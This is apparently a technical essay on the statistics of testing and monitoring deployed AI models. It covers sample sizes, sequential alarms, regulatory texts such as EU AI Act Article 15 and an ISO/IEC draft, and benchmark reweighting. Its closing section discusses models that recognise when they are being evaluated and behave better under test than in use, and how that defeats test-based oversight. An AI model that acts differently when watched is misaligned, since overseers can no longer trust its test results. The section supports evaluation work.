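For rare failures, a simple count can show the same thing. Suppose the standard requires an error rate below 1% on a named group that makes up 1% of the population, and specifies a sample of 1,000 cases from that population. A model that errs on a quarter of that group, and nowhere else, makes no errors in about 8% of such samples. Any rule that always passes a model with no observed errors therefore passes this one at least 8% of the time.

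To show that a test is large enough, the tester needs an upper bound, with numerical constants, on the error of an actual method. A lower bound cannot show this.

### Why a rate cannot set a sample size

Estimating B's error rate on the worst fifth takes over eleven times as many cases as estimating its average error rate to the same precision. Both can be estimated at the parametric rate n^(−1/2), but the constant multiplying that rate is about 0.97 for the worst fifth and 0.29 for the average.

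The problem is worse when nobody has calculated the constant. Suppose a theorem guarantees an error of at most C/√(αn), with C unspecified, and a tester wants an error of at most 0.05 at α = 0.20. The guarantee requires 2,000 cases if C is 1 and 200,000 if C is 10, so a protocol that only quotes the theorem does not settle how many cases to use. The required number of cases is even more sensitive to C when the rate is slower, as it is for stability at high thresholds.

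Testers can get the constant from a pilot sample or from a limit on the variance. A loss that is always 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so keeping the upper bound within 5 points of the estimate requires at most about 271 cases from the subpopulation, or about 1,350 from the whole population if the subpopulation makes up a fifth of it. A pilot may show that fewer cases are enough, but a pilot of 50 hard cases would estimate B's 25% error rate with a standard error of 6 points, so testers should plan for a range of error rates.

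### Monitoring after release

The population can change after a model passes. Suppose the operator grades a fresh batch of cases every week and raises an alarm whenever a test at the 5% level rejects the claim that the error rate is still within its limit. If the error rate is exactly at the limit all year, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 93%. Dividing the 5% level by 52 would keep that chance to at most 5%, but each test would still use only that week's cases.

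*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses sequential tests, which accumulate evidence over time and control the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The operator can check the results after every case and stop at any time. The method allows for any kind of shift and tests whether the risk has risen, so it tolerates harmless shifts. By contrast, if the ten groups changed in size, a detector of input shift would raise an alarm for model A even though A's error rate was still 10%.

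A simple test of this kind works like a bet against the claim that the model is still acceptable. Suppose B's error rate should stay at or below 10%, one point above its rate on the source. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each graded case:

- after an error, multiply the score by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5
- after a correct answer, multiply it by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944

At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 ≈ 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so an alarm set at 20 has a false alarm probability of at most 5%, however long the model is monitored.

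If the error rate rises to 15%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.0122 per case. The logarithm has to reach log 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 250 graded cases. The growth rate is the KL divergence between error rates of 15% and 10%, which is also the unrestricted stability of a model with a 10% error rate at a threshold of 15%.

The bet in this example is aimed at an error rate of 15%. If the rate rises only to 12%, the score tends to shrink and may never reach 20. A bet aimed at 12% would take about 1,400 cases to reach 20 in that case. An operator who does not know how large the rise will be can split the initial stake among several bets and add up their scores.

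The source risk is also an estimate, so an operator who sets the limit at "one point worse than before release" has to allow for sampling error in both estimates. The alarm also depends on which risk the operator tracks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the average risk since release, which responds slowly to late changes. If B serves 10,000 cases at an error rate of 9% and then deteriorates to 15%, its average error rate since release does not exceed 10% until after another 2,000 cases.

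The main obstacle is usually a lack of labels. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) lists obstacles identified from three workshops and 87 papers. It cites research which found that labels after release often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Workshop participants also asked for agreed baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review. Another of their open questions was how often to monitor. Sequential tests help with this because the false alarm probability is the same whether the operator checks hourly or monthly, but the operator still needs a threshold.

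*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true losses with predicted ones. Its alarm depends only on the inputs seen so far, and goes off when the share of them with predicted error above a threshold rises significantly. This can detect an increase in the share of B's hard cases. But if every label flipped while the inputs stayed the same, the alarm would go off no more often than without the change, because the data it uses would be identical in both cases. The same argument limits all estimates made without target labels.

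Prediction-powered methods combine the two approaches. In their basic form, they average the predicted loss over all production cases and correct it with the true losses on a few graded ones, much as the doubly robust estimator does. Suppose half of B's production cases are hard, and the operator has 10,000 production cases, 500 of them graded. Using only the graded cases, the operator can estimate B's 15% error rate with a standard error of 0.0160. Adding predictions based on group membership lowers the standard error only to 0.0154, because group membership is a weak predictor of whether B errs on a particular case. Predictions that identified individual errors would reduce the number of labels needed by much more.

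### Requirements in official texts

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment.

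These requirements do not specify an estimand, so a provider could declare B's 9% average error rate without stating which population it describes. The article requires consistent performance, which implies some concern with shift, but it does not define a set of shifts, a numerical limit or an acceptable probability of error. It leaves the measurement of accuracy and robustness to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the provision applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

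Technical standards could supply the missing details. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards on subjects including accuracy and robustness. The Commission explains in its request that once the Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a system that meets the standard is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. For a provider, the estimand in the standard may therefore matter more than the wording of the law.

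The robustness and accuracy parts of the planned standard EN 18229 are at an early stage. The German standards institute, DIN, opened its projects on both on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The accuracy part will contain terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard with that scope can hardly set one error limit for both sepsis and credit models, but it could require providers to state the population, the permitted shifts and the confidence level for each figure they declare.

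A separate international draft on statistical tests of robustness for neural networks, DIS 24029-3 by ISO/IEC (2025), is much more specific. It requires the organisation to document the intended domain of use and the conditions or alternate domains under study. One example is a subpopulation shift with a specified target, in which a speech system that serves equal numbers of men and women in its intended domain is assessed for when 80% of speakers are male. The draft also requires a threshold to be set before the assessment begins. However, it uses "stability" to mean that outputs stay the same when inputs change in specified ways, which is unrelated to KL divergence.

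For tests based on falling performance, the draft counts a system as robust if the measured drop between expected and unexpected conditions is below the threshold. As written, this rule makes no allowance for sampling error. In the earlier example with 400 hard cases and a limit of 30%, a model with a true error rate of 32% would pass about 18% of the time if its estimated error rate were compared with the limit, but less than 1% of the time if the upper bound were used. The rule also considers only the size of the drop, so a model that errs on half of all cases in both conditions counts as robust. Buyers therefore need a separate limit on the error rate.

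The draft's clause on operation requires regular tests on representative data, with the same thresholds as before release and more frequent testing for riskier uses. Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, which the clause does not mention. A sequential test would address this without changing the thresholds.

Of the American texts, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* is the most explicit about estimands, since it separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on a larger universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the larger universe, so whether one model is better can depend on which accuracy the evaluator means. The paper's statistical model describes sampling from one universe of questions and does not cover a shift to another. *Towards Best Practices for Automated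 Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST released for comment in January 2026, describes how to define objectives, select and run benchmarks, and report results.

In 2021, Subbaswamy and colleagues expected that product reviews of medical models, including those by the US Food and Drug Administration, would require developers to produce high-quality evaluations. They suggested giving users a "warning label" that describes the subpopulation on which a model does worst.

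| Text | Quantity to measure | Shift | Limit | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy metrics that the provider declares | Not defined | "Appropriate" level | Not mentioned |
| Draft DIS 24029-3, ISO/IEC | Drop in performance, among others | Organisation documents it | Organisation sets it beforehand | No allowance in the rule for drops |
| Statistical models for benchmarks, NIST | Benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy | None | None | Confidence intervals |
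| Guide to automated evaluation, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Whatever the evaluator defines in advance | Test conditions should resemble use | None | Power analysis |

A protocol could combine the last three rows with little conflict. The evaluator would take the definition of the estimand from NIST, the documented shift and the threshold set in advance from the ISO/IEC draft, and the power analysis from the International Network. The upper confidence bound would still have to come from the statistical literature.

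### Benchmark questions and user traffic

For a language model, P is usually the population of questions from which a benchmark draws its items, and Q is the mix of requests that users send. As the comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral showed, a different mix of easy and hard questions can change which model is more accurate. An evaluator who sorts both benchmark items and user requests by topic, language and difficulty can use the methods for a known target to reweight the benchmark results to match the requests.

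Treating the items as a random sample is an assumption. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, ten from each of 50 templates. If results on questions from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the benchmark is only about as informative as 135 independent questions. The International Network recommends diverse items partly because shared quirks can affect the results.

Repeated runs add another source of variation, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. For N questions with K runs each, the variance of the estimated accuracy on the larger universe is

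(variance between questions)/N + (variance within questions)/(NK).

Suppose a model scores 83% on 200 questions, with a between-question variance of 0.10 and a within-question variance of 0.041. The standard error is 2.7 points with one run per question and 2.3 with ten. More runs cannot bring it below 2.2, because the benchmark has only 200 questions. The standard error for accuracy on those 200 questions alone is 0.45 points with ten runs.

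The split between the two variances also affects worst-case performance. NIST compares two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one, the models answer questions about simple tables, and in the other they judge whether logical arguments are valid. Results on the table task were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions. At one extreme, a model would always fail 17% of the questions and never fail the others, so its error rate on the worst fifth of questions would be 85%. At the other extreme, it would fail every question 17% of the time, so its error rate on the worst fifth would be 17%. The real tasks lie between these extremes, and NIST's result suggests that the table task has the higher worst-case error, although the averages are the same.

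Other researchers, at Princeton University, argued in a comment on NIST's draft that accuracy is not enough and that consistency should count as a goal of its own. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They call their findings preliminary, but say they fit field reports that AI agents do worse in use than on benchmarks.

Long tasks create a support problem because affordable benchmarks contain few of them. Suppose only ten of a benchmark's 500 tasks would take an expert more than a day, while a fifth of user requests are that long. The model fails 10% of the short tasks and five of the ten long ones. Reweighting to match user requests gives an error rate of 18%. But the 95% interval for the error rate on long tasks runs from 19% to 81%, and this uncertainty alone means the overall rate could be between 12% and 24%. Even if the model succeeded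 on all ten long tasks, the upper bound on its error rate for such tasks would be 26%. If another 5% of requests are longer than any task in the benchmark, they add 5 percentage points of uncertainty that reweighting cannot reduce.

The weights can be hard to obtain as well. Estimating Q requires looking at what users send, and Rao and colleagues list privacy as a barrier to monitoring. Users may also change their requests in response to the model. If people bring harder problems to a more capable model, weights from the old model's traffic will overestimate the new model's performance in use.

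Reweighting by topic or length assumes that the model makes errors equally often on benchmark items and user requests of the same kind. Contamination breaks this assumption. If a fifth of the items were in the training data and the model has memorised their answers, a true error rate of 15% on new questions appears as 12% on the benchmark. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk.

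The choice of prompts also affects what an evaluation measures. An evaluator who rewrites prompts until the model performs as well as possible measures its best performance. That is a reasonable estimand for a study of dangerous capabilities, but a poor guide to how the model performs for customers who type one careless sentence. The International Network therefore bases how far to standardise prompts on the purpose of the evaluation, but advises using the same scoring criteria for every model.

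The measured loss may also be wrong when another language model does the grading. Suppose the grader misses a fifth of the errors and marks 5% of correct answers as errors. A true error rate of 10% then appears as 12.5%, and one of 30% appears as 27.5%. In a large test, a model with a true error rate of 30% would have a good chance of passing a limit of 28%, because the confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not grading error. The International Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For a claim about user traffic, the sample has to represent that traffic, since the grader may do worse on requests unlike those in the benchmark.

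### Models that recognise a test

Rao and colleagues report that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. If they do, the loss depends on both the request and an attribute T, which records whether the model classifies the situation as a test. If the model recognises every test case and never mistakes ordinary use for a test, T has one value throughout P and the other throughout Q. The overlap condition then fails completely, regardless of the questions' topics and lengths.

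Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases when it recognises a test. Its error rate in ordinary use could also be 5%, or it could be 60%. The test results have the same distribution either way, so the upper confidence bound converges to 5% as the sample grows, even if the true rate in ordinary use is 60%. Estimates of worst-case subpopulation performance and stability have the same problem, because both reweight only the behaviour that the test recorded.

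Partial recognition leaves some information. If the model recognises a share d of the test cases and its overall error rate on the test is e, its error rate on the unrecognised cases is at most

e/(1 − d).

With an error rate of 5%, the bound is 10% if half of the cases are recognised and 100% if 95% are. To use this bound, an evaluator has to estimate d separately, allow for sampling error in both d and the error rate, and assume that the unrecognised cases resemble ordinary use.

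Test cases copied from real requests come from Q instead of P, and they are harder to recognise than artificial ones. Copying helps if the wording of a request would reveal the test, but not if the model can recognise the test from its surroundings, such as the tools available to it or an unusually empty file system. Grading a random sample of what the model does in ordinary use avoids both the distribution shift and these clues, provided that the model cannot tell which cases will be graded. Monitors that look only at inputs cannot replace this grading, because the inputs may be the same whether the model behaves well or badly.
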